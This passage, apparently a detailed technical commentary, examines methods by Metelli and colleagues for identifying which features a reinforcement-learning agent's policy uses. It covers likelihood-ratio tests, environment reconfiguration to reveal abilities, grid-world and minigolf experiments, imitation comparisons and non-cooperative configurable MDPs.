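The bound on β still falls as the record grows, but slowly. Suppose the observer knows that the agent takes each move at least 10% of the time in every state, which puts κ at 0.017. With σ² at 0.5, about 4.4 million choices are needed before the bound guarantees a 0.93 chance of finding the feature. The noncentral approximation puts the number at 800. The bound is so loose because the proof uses the worst-determined direction at several steps, and the losses from those steps multiply.

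Metelli and colleagues rely on Wilks's theorem to choose the threshold, rather than on these bounds, because κ is unknown in practice. For long records, their proof limits α to δ times the share of listed parameters that are zero in the agent's policy, which is slightly tighter than a limit of δ. This explains why, in the grid world, false inclusions hardly change as the number of episodes grows, while missed abilities become rarer.

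The exponential bounds show which quantities matter, but I would not use them to plan an experiment. I would instead guess the smallest effect worth finding, compute its gap and use the noncentral approximation.

### When the number of parameters is large

Wilks's theorem applies to long records, and the length needed depends on the number of parameters. With two parameters, a short record is enough. If the agent in the example goes up half the time whether the feature is on or off, the chance of wrongly concluding after 200 choices that the feature affects its behavior is about 0.006, close to the intended 0.005.

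The test's guarantee can fail when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. A two-action Boltzmann policy is a logistic regression model, and *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Is Asymptotically a Rescaled Chi-Square* (2017) covers the case in which the two numbers grow in proportion. As the title indicates, the likelihood ratio statistic then approaches a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant. If that constant is above 1, the usual threshold is too low and the rate of false inclusions exceeds δ.

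The discrete grid world may come close to this situation. It has 48 weights, from 16 indicators and three scored moves, and the shortest record in a related imitation experiment, ten episodes of at most 50 steps, contains at most 500 observations. Gaussian policies with known noise are safer because their chi-squared distribution is exact for a fixed set of states.

### When the agent is nearly deterministic

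The bounds assume that κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix over all permitted parameter vectors θ, is above zero. For a Gaussian policy, the matrix doesn't depend on θ, so this is easy to satisfy. For a Boltzmann policy, Metelli and colleagues show that the matrix is nonsingular at each θ if every move has positive probability and the features are linearly independent. But they also let θ be any real vector, which makes κ zero.

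In the example, each state contributes to the Fisher matrix in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of going up. With no weight on the feature, κ is 0.0013 at an intercept of 5 and below 0.00001 at an intercept of 10. Because κ keeps approaching zero as the intercept grows, it has no positive lower bound, so the theorems as stated cover no Boltzmann policy, including the one in the grid world. Limiting the parameters to a bounded set, as the 10% assumption above did, fixes this. Larger limits require more observations, since κ shrinks exponentially as the permitted scores grow.

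This matters in practice because optimization often pushes an agent toward deterministic behavior. If going right is always the better move, a Boltzmann agent can always improve by raising that move's score, so no finite score is optimal. The agents in the grid-world experiments stay random partly because their training stops after 200 gradient steps.

The observer's estimates can also become infinite. If the agent goes up in all 100 choices with the feature on and in 50 of 100 with it off, raising θ₂ always improves the fit. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, study when this happens. The best estimate is finite when the data are not linearly separated, which roughly means that no weighted sum of the features divides the states where the agent chose one move from those where it chose the other. Whether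 a finite estimate exists and how accurate it is depend on the number of features and how strongly the agent responds to them.

The likelihood-ratio test can still work when an estimate is infinite, because the likelihood approaches a finite maximum. In this record λ₂ is 86.3, so the observer correctly concludes that the agent uses the feature. The test may fail when several features can explain the same sharp division.

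Suppose an agent goes up only when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away, and the observer lists an intercept, the distance and the square root of the distance. Any two of the three can produce a score that changes sign at 5 metres, and scaling up that score makes the fit arbitrarily close to perfect. Removing any one parameter therefore doesn't worsen the fit, so all three statistics are zero. The simplified rule then attributes none of the three parameters to the agent, although the agent's behaviour depends entirely on distance. The observer would learn more from an agent that acted somewhat randomly, because the way its probability of going up changed with distance would favour one combination over the others.

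With continuous actions, the test needs fewer observations when the agent acts less randomly. For a Gaussian policy with a single action, the gap is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so halving the standard deviation of an agent's steering noise cuts the number of observations needed to a quarter.

### When observations depend on each other

The theorems assume that each recorded state is an independent draw, but in a real run each state depends on the one before. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that a technique called blocking can extend the results to stationary processes in which the influence of past states fades exponentially fast. Blocking divides a record into stretches and uses those far enough apart to be almost independent.

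Part of the theory still holds without blocking, though the paper does not make this argument. If the policy depends only on the current state, the agent's random choice at each step is independent of the past given that state, even when successive states are correlated. The deviations t̄ therefore still average out, and the bound on the parameter error holds. However, the observed states may vary too little. A thousand steps along the same bend may contain few states that distinguish one sensor from another, in which case κ̂ will be small.

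Randomness that persists across actions is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent holds each action for two steps, during which the feature stays the same, and the observer counts both steps. Every λ is then twice what it should be, and the chance of falsely crediting a useless feature rises from 0.005 to 0.047. More data does not correct this. The observer has to count decisions rather than time steps, or treat whole episodes as the independent units.

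### When the agent is only nearly optimal

The test identifies the parameters that the agent's actual policy uses, whether or not that policy is optimal. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered set may therefore lack parameters that an optimal agent would need. Metelli and colleagues point out that it may also contain parameters that are useless for optimal behaviour.

These extra parameters are correctly included, and some imperfection in an agent's learning can help an observer identify its abilities. For example, when the goal lies along the right edge of the grid, an agent that has learned imperfectly may keep small weights on its row. These weights serve no purpose, but they show that the agent perceives its row.

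Small weights, however, take many observations to detect. If the agent in the example had learned a weight of 0.1 on the feature instead of 0.62, it would go up 52.5% of the time with the feature on. The observer would then need about 30,000 choices to have a 0.93 chance of detecting the weight.

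## Choosing an environment in which the agent would use the ability

If an observer cannot record the 30,000 choices needed to detect a weight of 0.1, they can try to increase the weight by changing the environment so that the feature matters more to the agent. Detecting a larger weight takes a much shorter record.

In the two-action example, the statistic after 200 choices was 4.62, below the threshold of 7.88. Suppose the observer changes the environment so that going up is worth more when the feature is on. After relearning, the agent goes up in 90 of 100 choices when the feature is on and still in 50 of 100 when it is off.

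| | Original environment | Changed environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Up" with the feature off | 50 in 100 | 50 in 100 |
| "Up" with the feature on | 65 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| Estimated weight on the feature | 0.62 | 2.20 |
| Log-likelihood, full family | −134.059 | −101.823 |
| Log-likelihood without the feature | −136.371 | −122.173 |
| λ₂ | 4.62 | 40.70 |

The statistic is now about five times the threshold. If these rates are the agent's true probabilities, the noncentral approximation puts the chance of missing the feature with 200 choices at about 1 in 5,000, compared with about 3 in 4 in the original environment. A 0.93 chance of finding it would require about 90 choices, compared with 800 in the original environment.

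A low statistic is also more informative in the changed environment. In the original environment, it could mean that the agent lacks the ability, has no use for it, or uses it too weakly to show in the record. In the changed environment, an agent that had learned to use the feature would almost never produce a statistic below 7.88, so a lower value suggests that the agent cannot use the feature or has not learned to. The observer needs to know roughly how strongly a capable agent would respond to draw this conclusion.

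### The ideal test environment

Metelli and colleagues propose placing the agent in an environment where the tested parameter is "maximally important" for the optimal policy. They formalize this importance as the likelihood gap, because a larger gap makes the test less likely to miss an ability the agent has.

Let T be the set of parameters to test, which often has only one member. For each configuration ω, let θ(ω) be the policy with the highest return in the whole candidate space, and let θ₋(ω) be the one with the highest return among the policies that hold T at zero. The ideal configuration maximises

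ℓ(θ₋(ω)) − ℓ(θ(ω))

Here ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood of the actions that an agent following θ(ω) would take. The difference measures how badly the policy of an agent that lacks the ability would explain the behaviour of an agent that has it. For a row sensor on the grid, the difference is zero when the whole right edge is the goal and large when the goal is halfway up that edge.

(The papers call the tested set I, although in their identification rules I is the set of parameters that the observer keeps. Anyone implementing the formula should check which parameters it holds at zero.)

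To evaluate this difference for one new configuration, the observer needs two optimal policies for an environment in which nobody has seen the agent act. The observer has only the episodes that the agent produced in the old environment with its old policy. It can reweight these episodes to estimate how another policy would do in another environment, but the estimates get worse the more the policy or the environment differs from what the episodes cover, and here both change. The observer would also have to repeat the calculation for every configuration it considers.

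With an accurate simulator and a known reward, the observer could avoid this problem by training two simulated agents in each candidate environment, one with the parameter and one without it. This would be slow, but it would give the gap directly, along with the chance of missing the ability. Metelli and colleagues do not compare their method with this approach, although a 5 by 5 grid seems small enough to make the comparison feasible.

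### Assuming that the agent takes a single learning step

Their substitute for the ideal assumes that the agent reaches its new policy in one gradient step. Let θ₀ be the agent's policy in the old environment, with the tested parameters at zero. Metelli and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the gap as follows:

1. In the new environment, the agent moves its parameters in the direction in which the return rises fastest. With step size η, its new policy is θ(ω) = θ₀ + η ∇J_ω(θ₀).
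2. An agent that cannot change the tested parameters takes the same step in all the others and leaves T at zero. The two new policies therefore differ only in T, by η ∇_T J_ω(θ₀).
3. The average negative log-likelihood is lowest at the policy the agent actually follows, so its slope there is zero. For the linear policies of the previous section, its curvature is at least κ in every direction, so a policy at distance D has a value higher by at least ½κD².
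4. Substituting the distance from step 2 gives

gap ≥ ½ κ η² ‖∇_T J_ω(θ₀)‖²

If κ and η are constants, the observer only has to find the configuration with the largest squared gradient in the tested parameters. For a single parameter, this is the environment where an agent that ignores a sensor would gain most quickly by starting to use it.

The bound has two advantages that the papers do not mention. First, it depends only on the gradient in T, so the observer does not need to know which other parameters the agent controls. The ideal formula assumes that the agent controls the whole candidate space, whereas the real agent may lack several abilities. Second, the bound also holds for the comparison that the test actually makes. The test uses the best-fitting policy with T at zero, which may fit better than the policy in step 2, but every policy with T at zero is at least η‖∇_T J_ω(θ₀)‖ away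 from the agent's new policy.

A single step can be a poor guide when an ability becomes useful only after the agent has learned something else. Suppose the observer raises a car's top speed to find out whether the agent perceives obstacles, but the agent has never had a reason to use full throttle. Under its old policy the car still drives slowly, so the return hardly depends on the obstacle sensor and the gradient is close to zero. The sensor becomes valuable only after the agent has learned to drive fast, so an observer who relied on a single step would pass over a good test.

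Another weakness is that κ depends on which states the agent visits, and these change with the configuration. Suppose each choice in the two-action example is a separate task, going up with the feature on earns a reward of 1, and the observer can set the share q of choices in which the feature is on. The slope of the return in θ₂ is then q · p(1 − p), where p is the chance of going up with the feature on. This slope is largest at q = 1. But if the feature is always on, raising its weight has the same effect as raising the intercept, so κ and λ₂ are both zero, however long the record is. An observer who maximised the gradient alone would therefore choose q = 1, where the test cannot work.

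Multiplying the squared gradient by an estimate of κ at the fitted policy would rule out this setting. Metelli and colleagues leave κ out of their objective, and their experiments do not show how often the omission matters.

### Estimating the gradient from old episodes

The gradient in the new environment still has to come from episodes recorded in the old one. For this, the observer uses importance weights, which count an episode more heavily if it would be more common in the new environment. The weight of episode i up to step t is

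wᵢ,ₜ = [ μ_ω(sᵢ,₀) / μ_ω₀(sᵢ,₀) ] · ∏_{j≤t} [ p_ω(sᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ | sᵢ,ⱼ, aᵢ,ⱼ) / p_ω₀(sᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ | sᵢ,ⱼ, aᵢ,ⱼ) ]

The first ratio corrects for the change in starting states and the others for the change in how the environment responds to actions. In the grid worlds, the observer can only change the starting distribution, so all the other ratios are 1. The estimated gradient is

∇̂J_ω(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ · wᵢ,ₜ · Σ_{j≤t} ∇ log π_θ(aᵢ,ⱼ | sᵢ,ⱼ)

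where n now counts episodes. The last sum shows how the policy parameters affect the probabilities of the actions taken so far. Each reward therefore counts only towards the actions that came before it. An action that tends to precede high rewards pushes the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely.

The full objective subtracts a penalty from the squared gradient:

C_T(ω) = ‖∇̂_T J_ω(θ₀)‖² − ζ √( d̂₂(ω‖ω₀) / n )

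d̂₂(ω‖ω₀) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of the whole episode, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Metelli and colleagues call d̂₂ the estimated 2-Rényi divergence between the two environments. (Strictly, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared weight.)

The penalty makes the observer less likely to choose configurations for which the record contains too few relevant episodes. Suppose the goal was in the top row in 10% of the old episodes, and the observer considers putting it there in 90% of the new ones. Old episodes with the goal in the top row get a weight of 9, and the others get a weight of 1/9. The average squared weight is about 8.1, so 100 old episodes give about as much information as 12 new ones. If the configuration changes the dynamics, the ratios for each step are multiplied together. If this increases the average squared weight by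 a factor of 1.2 per step, it increases by a factor of 38 over 20 steps.

Without a penalty, the search would favor configurations whose gradients are badly estimated. The expected square of a noisy estimate is the square of the true value plus the variance of the estimate, so these configurations look better than they are. With the penalty, the observer moves to nearby environments first and collects new data there.

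The estimate of d̂₂ can be misleading. If the old record contains no episode with the goal in the top row, a configuration that always puts it there gives every recorded episode a weight of zero, and the penalty disappears. The estimated gradient is also zero, so it does not steer the search toward that configuration, but it also gives no indication if the configuration would be useful.

Choosing ζ is also awkward, because doubling all the rewards quadruples the squared gradient but leaves the penalty unchanged. Metelli and colleagues use 0.125 in the discrete grid world, 0.25 in minigolf and 0.000001 in the continuous grid world. They give no rule for choosing ζ, so a new task probably requires trial and error.

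### The probing loop

With this objective, the observer can alternate between testing the agent and changing its environment. The loop for the simplified rule works as follows:

1. Let the agent learn in a starting environment and record its behaviour.
2. Run the test and credit the agent with every parameter above the threshold.
3. Pick an uncredited parameter and find the configuration that maximises the objective for it, using the latest record.
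4. Put the agent in that environment, let it relearn, and record its behaviour again.
5. Run the test on the new record and add any newly credited parameters to the list.
6. If the chosen parameter is still uncredited, return to step 3. After a fixed number of attempts, move on to the next uncredited parameter.

Step 5 tests all the parameters, so an environment chosen for one ability may reveal others. For example, an agent that has to find a goal in an unfamiliar row may also start using its column sensor.

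The observer can make several attempts per parameter to reach environments that the first record could not support, because each attempt moves a limited distance and the next starts from data collected there. In the preprint's pseudocode, the search for each new parameter restarts from the original environment and record. This keeps the searches separate, but it doesn't use later records, which may have better coverage.

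The loop ends after the last attempt on the last parameter, whether or not the attempts were informative. If the observer never found an environment in which a parameter would have been useful, the parameter's absence from the final list is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the ability. For each uncredited parameter, it would be sensible to report how large a gap a capable agent would have produced in the best environment tried.

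### Data and learning costs

The basic test needs only states and actions, but the probing loop also needs the agent's rewards, because the observer cannot compute the gradient without them. Researchers have designed environments to reveal unknown rewards, but that is a different problem. Computing the importance weights also requires a model of how each configuration changes the starting states and the dynamics.

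The rewards could also help identify parameters that the agent cannot control, though Metelli and colleagues do not discuss this use. Once an agent has finished learning, the return should have zero slope in every parameter it controls, because otherwise the agent could still improve. If the estimated slope in the original environment is clearly different from zero for a parameter that the agent has not been credited with controlling, this is evidence that the agent cannot change it. This test does not require reconfiguring the environment. The evidence is weaker for agents that stopped learning early, like those in the grid-world experiments.

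Relearning is probably the most demanding part of the method. In the discrete grid world, the agent takes 200 learning steps with a batch size of 250. If the batch size counts episodes, as it normally does for this learning algorithm, each training run uses 50,000 episodes. The longest record in the related imitation experiment has 3,000. With 16 features and three attempts for each, an agent that used none of the features would have to relearn 48 times, for a total of 2.4 million episodes. This is feasible in a simulation, but with a physical robot or a human driver the observer could make only a few attempts.

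In the slides on his thesis, Metelli notes that configuring the environment happens less often than updating the policy and might be expensive. He gives a version of the general Conf-MDP problem that subtracts the cost of the configuration from the return. The identification objective has no such term, but an observer could add one, or could order the attempts to test several parameters with one change of environment.

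The loop also assumes that the agent adapts. An agent with a fixed policy will not start using a sensor when it becomes useful. A new environment may still help by taking the agent to states where an existing response becomes visible, but it cannot create a new response.

### Repeated tests and false inclusions

Each new record adds another chance of a false positive. A parameter that the agent cannot change is zero in every environment, but random variation can push its statistic above the threshold in any of them. The observer then adds the parameter to the list and does not test it again.

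The threshold of Metelli and colleagues spreads the total error probability δ over the d tests on one record and does not account for further records. The preprint's pseudocode for the simplified rule uses the same threshold every time. Its pseudocode for the combinatorial rule mentions an adjusted level δ′ in the first step but does not define it or use it again. Neither the preprint nor the journal version gives a correction for repeated configurations.

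The effect can be large. Suppose the agent controls nothing, and the observer lists 20 parameters, makes three attempts for each and sets δ at 0.01. There are up to 61 records, including the first. If each record has a 1% chance of producing a false inclusion, the chance of at least one false inclusion is about 46%.

A simple remedy is to divide δ by the maximum number of records as well as by the number of parameters. The threshold then rises from 12.1 to about 19.9, and each record has to be about 43% longer to keep the 0.93 chance of finding an ability. That increase seems reasonable, particularly since a well-chosen environment can shorten the necessary record by far more. The changed two-action environment shortened it by a factor of almost nine.

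The loop also wastes some evidence because it judges each record separately. Suppose a parameter's statistic is 6 in each of three environments and the threshold is 7.88. The observer never concludes that the agent can change the parameter, although all three results suggest that it can. For an agent that cannot change the parameter, the sum of the three statistics approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 12.84 with probability 0.005. The sum here is 18, so a combined test at the same error level would detect the ability.

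### Moving the start and the goal on a grid

The main experiment uses a 5-by-5 grid. The agent can move in four directions and has to reach a target cell within 50 steps. In the journal version, each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The observer can change the probability of each starting cell and each target cell.

The candidate features are the 16 row and column indicators described earlier. In each of 25 runs, Metelli and colleagues give the agent a random subset of these features' parameters. They then compare identification in the original environment alone with identification that also uses the probing loop, allowing three attempts per feature and setting δ to 0.01.

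The share of abilities that the observer misses falls faster over more episodes with the probing loop than without it. The share of false inclusions stays roughly level either way. Repeated testing could still be harmful, because one false inclusion among many parameters makes a run's final list wrong but adds little to the average share.

The comparison may also favour the probing loop for a reason unrelated to the choice of environment. Metelli and colleagues plot the errors against the number of episodes used for identification, but do not say whether this number is per environment or the total. If it is per environment, the loop has many more episodes and many more chances to credit the agent with each parameter. A fairer comparison would give the observer in the fixed environment as many records as the loop, or would include an observer who picks new environments at random, which would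 also show how much the gradient objective contributes.

In one run of the loop, the agent perceives its own row and column and the goal's row, but not the goal's column. At first, most episodes start with the agent in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The agent can do well by going right, and the first test identifies only features of its own column as ones it perceives.

The observer then goes through the remaining features, first those for the agent's position and then those for the goal's. The new configurations spread the starting positions of agent and goal over more and more of the grid, until those positions are almost uniformly random. The goal's row now differs between episodes, so the agent has to use it. The observer eventually credits the agent with all the features it has and with none of the four for the goal's column.

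The result for the goal's column is more convincing than it would have been under the original starting distribution. That distribution nearly always put the goal in the same corner, so an agent that perceived the goal's column would have had little use for the information. With the goal spread across the grid, such an agent could have used it to take much shorter routes. Metelli and colleagues say that the observer could hardly have identified the correct policy space from the original distribution.

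Spreading the starting positions has two effects that the experiment does not separate. It gives the agent a reason to learn to use the rows, and it fills the record with episodes in which the rows vary. An agent may already have had a weight on the goal's row that the observer could not detect because the goal was almost always at the bottom. To measure the two effects separately, the observer could record an agent trained in the original environment from the new starting positions, without letting it relearn. Any ability the observer detects in this record is one the agent was already using. If this change in recording accounted for most of the improvement, relearning would often be unnecessary.

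### Continuous positions

In the continuous version, the agent chooses its horizontal and vertical speed and has to enter a circular goal region. It starts at a random point near a centre, and the observer can move both this centre and the goal's. The policy is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 in each direction, so the observer can compute the best fit exactly instead of searching for it. The candidate features are the 50 overlapping patches of space described earlier.

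Metelli and colleagues compare 25 runs with and without the probing loop, each giving the agent a random set of features. The number of missed abilities again falls faster with the loop over more episodes.

In the earlier run where the agent lacks only the ten features for a goal in the top two rows, the observer works through the patches from the bottom left to the top right, first for the agent's position and then for the goal's. The agent's average starting point follows the first patch whose feature the observer has not yet credited to the agent. From there the agent often passes through the patch on its way to the goal, so the corresponding weight affects its return. By the end, the observer has credited the agent with exactly the 40 features it has.

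This run shows that the objective can pick sensible environments when each feature corresponds to a place. The observer brings the agent to the patch that corresponds to the feature, much as an optician places a letter in one part of the visual field. It is less clear how well the objective works for abilities that have no location.

### A smaller gain in minigolf

Minigolf provides such a case. The six candidate features are the functions of the distance x and the friction f listed earlier, and the observer can change only the length of the putter. In each of 100 runs, Metelli and colleagues give the agent a random subset of the features and allow up to ten attempts per feature, with an episode lasting at most 20 strokes. (They also use minigolf to study the choice of a putter for a particular player, which the next section covers.)

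The benefit of reconfiguration is less visible here than in the grid worlds. Metelli and colleagues report that it helps for some features, such as √x and √(xf), but they do not explain why the gain is smaller.

One likely reason is that the features x and √x are closely correlated. If x is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation is 0.98. When the observer removes one of the two from the fit, the other can replace most of its contribution, so the likelihood gap stays small even if the agent relies heavily on distance. Changing the putter's length changes how hard the agent should hit the ball, but x and √x remain closely correlated.

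The observer also has less control in minigolf than on the grid, because the putter length affects all six features, while the grid's starting distribution can make one row or patch important without affecting the others. It might help to configure the starting distance and the friction of the green instead. Having very short and very long putts in the same record would make the difference between x and √x easier to see, and large differences in friction would give an agent that perceives f a stronger reason to use it.

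## Using the result to set the environment and to imitate the agent

Metelli and colleagues also use minigolf to show how an identified policy space can be used. They compare an agent that perceives both the distance to the hole and the friction of the green with one that perceives only the distance. Hitting the ball past the hole ends the episode with a large penalty, so an agent that cannot adjust its stroke to the friction has to putt more cautiously. The best putter length is 5 for the agent that perceives friction and 11.5 for the one that doesn't.

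### Choosing a putter for an agent that cannot perceive friction

The observer has to pick a putter for the distance-only agent. Metelli and colleagues compare four ways of doing this over 100 runs:

- Draw a length at random between 1 and 15.
- Assume that the agent perceives friction, and choose 5.
- Identify the agent's features with the simplified rule, and choose the best length for an agent with those features.
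- Use the true policy space, and choose 11.5.

The agent does about as well with the putter chosen from its identified features as with the one chosen from the true policy space, and clearly better than with a putter of length 5. The paper plots the returns without giving their values, so the remaining difference is hard to quantify.

A wrong assumption about the agent can be worse than making no assumption. The putter length that suits an agent with a sense of friction is 6.5 away from this agent's best length of 11.5, while a random length is on average 4.4 away. The effect on the return depends on how steeply it falls on either side of the best length.

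The distance-only agent is easier to equip correctly. The observer credits an agent with an ability only when there is evidence for it, so an observer who has watched too briefly will assume that the agent doesn't perceive friction, which is true of this agent. The same assumption about the other agent would lead the observer to choose a putter length near 11.5 when the best length is 5. Metelli and colleagues do not report that case, which would have been the harder test.

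The observer could also skip identification and let the agent practise with putters of different lengths. Trying every half unit from 1 to 15 takes 29 rounds of learning. The probing loop from the previous section could take 60 rounds, because it allows ten attempts for each of six features. Identification makes more sense if the observer already has a long enough record, or if there are too many settings to try. For example, a car with five adjustable parts and ten positions for each has 100,000 possible set-ups. In that case the observer also needs a simulator and the agent's reward to work out which set-up would suit an agent with the identified abilities.

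### Copying an expert

Metelli and colleagues also test imitation on the discrete grid. An expert with a random subset of the features provides between 10 and 3,000 episodes, and the imitator fits a policy to the recorded actions. Plain maximum likelihood fits all 48 weights, including those that the expert doesn't control. With few episodes, it overfits by picking up chance patterns in the expert's moves. An imitator that knows the expert's policy space can leave the extra weights at zero.

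Two standard remedies for overfitting don't require identification. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Lasso adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero and shrinks the others.

To compare the imitator with the expert, Metelli and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

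D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the expert's probability of action a in some state and q(a) is the imitator's. The divergence is zero only if p and q are the same. Suppose the expert in the two-action example goes up with probability 0.50 when the feature is off and 0.65 when it is on, while the imitator ignores the feature and goes up with probability 0.575 in both cases. The divergence is then 0.0114 with the feature off and 0.0117 with it on. The average, 0.0116, is the likelihood gap from the earlier calculation.

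The appendix gives two other measures. Parameter error is the distance between the expert's weight vector and the imitator's. Feature error is the distance between their feature expectations, which are discounted averages of the features over a whole run. Feature error therefore reflects which states the imitator reaches as well as what it does in states the expert visited. Lower is better on all three measures.

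| | Divergence × 1,000, 10 episodes | 3,000 episodes | Feature error, 10 episodes | 3,000 episodes | Parameter error, 10 episodes | 3,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified, with configuration | 0.086 | 0.011 | 12.26 | 1.66 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| Identified, original environment only | 0.226 | 0.033 | 16.38 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| True parameters known | 0.141 | 0.031 | 2.69 | 0.76 | 10.8 | 4.7 |
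| Plain maximum likelihood | 0.200 | 0.036 | 3.03 | 0.71 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| Ridge, multiple of 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.032 | 2.84 | 0.78 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Lasso, multiple of 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.030 | 2.87 | 0.80 | 12.6 | 5.3 |

Identification with configuration performs best on divergence at every record length. Metelli and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the other methods, and they consider divergence a more robust measure than parameter error.

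The other two measures are less favourable to the configured method. Its parameter error is lower than that of identification in the original environment up to 300 episodes but higher from 1,000 on, though always lower than that of plain maximum likelihood. Its feature error is about four times that of plain maximum likelihood at 10 episodes and still more than twice as large at 3,000. The main text shows only divergence and parameter error.

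### Why a strict test can hurt an imitator

With 10 episodes, identification in the original environment does slightly worse than plain maximum likelihood on divergence and far worse on feature error. This is probably because such a short record reveals few of the expert's abilities, and the imitator can't use the others. An imitator that ignores the goal's row may copy most of the expert's moves and still go to the wrong cell.

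The threshold makes this worse because it guards against false inclusions, which usually harm an imitator less than missed abilities do. In the two-action example, the observer left the feature out after 200 choices. An imitator that also leaves it out has an expected divergence of about 0.014, of which 0.0116 comes from the missing feature and the rest from error in the estimated intercept. If it keeps the feature, both weights have some estimation error, but the expected divergence is only about 0.005. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing models that predict well, keeps a parameter if its statistic is above 2, so it would have kept the feature, whose statistic was 4.62. An observer who only wants to imitate the agent would probably do better with a threshold like Akaike's.

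With ridge and lasso, the difficulty is choosing the multiple. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 improves ridge from 0.157 to 0.127 at 10 episodes but worsens it from 0.032 to 0.071 at 3,000. An imitator would have to choose the multiple for the record at hand, for example by checking the fit on held-out episodes.

### Why the configured method beats the fit that knows the true parameters

Oddly, the configured method has a lower divergence than a fit given the set of parameters the expert controls. At 10 episodes the divergences are 0.086 and 0.141, a difference that could be chance over 25 runs. At 1,000 episodes they are 0.014 and 0.036, a difference far too large to be chance.

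A smaller set of parameters can sometimes predict better than the true set, because leaving out a weak parameter may reduce estimation error more than it worsens the fit. This might explain some of the gap for short records. With long records, the observer should recover nearly the whole true set, so the two fits should be almost the same.

The results also suggest that the choice of parameters no longer matters much with long records. At 3,000 episodes, plain maximum likelihood, identification in the original environment and the fit with known parameters all have errors between 0.031 and 0.036, while the configured method has an error of 0.011. Tripling the data from 1,000 to 3,000 episodes should cut the sampling error to about a third, but the error of plain maximum likelihood only falls from 0.039 to 0.036. Most of the remaining error must therefore have another cause, perhaps the limit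 of 1,000 updates on each fit.

The more plausible explanation is that the comparison uses different data. Divergence is an average over states, and Metelli and colleagues do not say which environment the states for the configured method come from. If they come from the reconfigured grids, the expert may be easier to copy in those states. The expert has also relearned in those grids, so the imitator may be copying a different policy. The other measures fit this explanation. The configured method is no closer to the expert's weights than the fit with known parameters, and its feature error stays high at 3,000 episodes, while identification in the original environment reduces the error to 0.74. A fair comparison would average every method's divergence over the same fresh episodes from the original environment.

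The comparison is unbalanced in another way. Metelli and colleagues leave out imitation methods that need to interact with the expert or the environment, on the grounds that the imitator has only a fixed record, but the configured method has the expert learn and act again in new environments. The appendix does include two of the excluded methods, adapted to use importance weights instead of interaction, and they perform badly. Maximum causal entropy, which looks for a policy with the expert's feature expectations, has a feature error above 26 at 10 episodes. Metelli and colleagues attribute such results to the narrow range of states in a near-optimal expert's record. Plain maximum likelihood on the reconfigured episodes would have been a more useful comparison, because it would separate the benefit of the extra data from the benefit of identification.

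The printed scale may also be wrong. The expected divergence of a maximum likelihood fit is roughly the number of weights divided by twice the number of observations. The longest record has at most 150,000 observations, so with 48 weights the expected divergence is at least about 0.00016. If the table shows divergences multiplied by 1,000, according to the caption, the divergence for plain maximum likelihood was 0.000036, less than a quarter of that. The values are more plausible without the factor of 1,000, which does not affect the ranking.

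On this evidence, identification can help an imitator that has a moderate number of recorded episodes. At 300 episodes, for example, identification in the original environment has a lower parameter error than plain maximum likelihood (7.2 versus 9.6), though its divergence is slightly higher (0.078 versus 0.067). The claim that configuring the environment makes imitation much better needs to be tested on the same data for each method.

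### When the observer and the agent want different things

In minigolf the observer and the agent have the same goal. But a supermarket owner who arranges the shelves wants customers to spend more, while the customers want to find what they need and leave. *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) models such cases by giving the observer and the agent separate reward functions. The observer picks one of M configurations, and the agent responds with a policy that maximizes its own reward. If several policies do so, the agent plays the one the observer prefers. The observer knows its own reward function and how each configuration works, but not the agent's reward function.

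So the observer has to learn how the agent will respond to each configuration. It could treat the configurations as black boxes, try them all and record the average return of each. UCB1, a standard algorithm for this kind of choice, adds a margin for uncertainty to each average and picks the configuration with the highest total. Its regret, the total return lost by not choosing the best configuration from the start, keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

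Ramponi and colleagues do better by using the agent's actions. For each configuration, the observer keeps a list of the actions that the agent might take in each state at each step. At first the list contains every action. Once the observer has seen the agent act there, it keeps only the action it saw. It then works out the highest return that it could get if the agent took the most favourable action still on each list, and plays the configuration that looks best on this optimistic estimate, or on the UCB1 estimate if that is lower. A single visit is enough to settle each entry, so there is only a limited amount to learn. The regret therefore stays below a fixed limit, however many episodes follow:

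expected regret ≤ constant · M H³ S² ρ

Here H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. The factor ρ allows for agents that act randomly. It is 1 if the agent is deterministic and at most S·H otherwise.

If the observer also receives noisy readings of the agent's reward, it can learn from one configuration what the agent will do in another. The reward is the same in every configuration, so the observer can estimate it from all the episodes, compute what each action is worth to the agent, and rule out actions that cannot be the agent's best. The limit on regret then no longer depends on M, provided the agent has some minimum chance of reaching each state under every configuration.

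These limits are loose. The first experiment has a 3 by 3 grid, ten steps per episode and ten configurations, so M H³ S² is 810,000. An observer cannot lose more than 20,000 in the experiment's 2,000 episodes whatever it does. The measured results are much better than the limit suggests. The observer earns a reward whenever the agent is in the central cell, and can adjust an obstacle there that holds the agent up. With reward readings, the observer stops choosing inferior configurations in fewer than 500 episodes, while the regret of UCB1 continues to grow. In a second experiment a teacher prefers hard exercises and a student prefers easy ones, and the advantage of the reward readings grows with the number of configurations. (In his thesis slides, Metelli treats teaching as a cooperative problem, in which inferring the student's capabilities is a side goal.)

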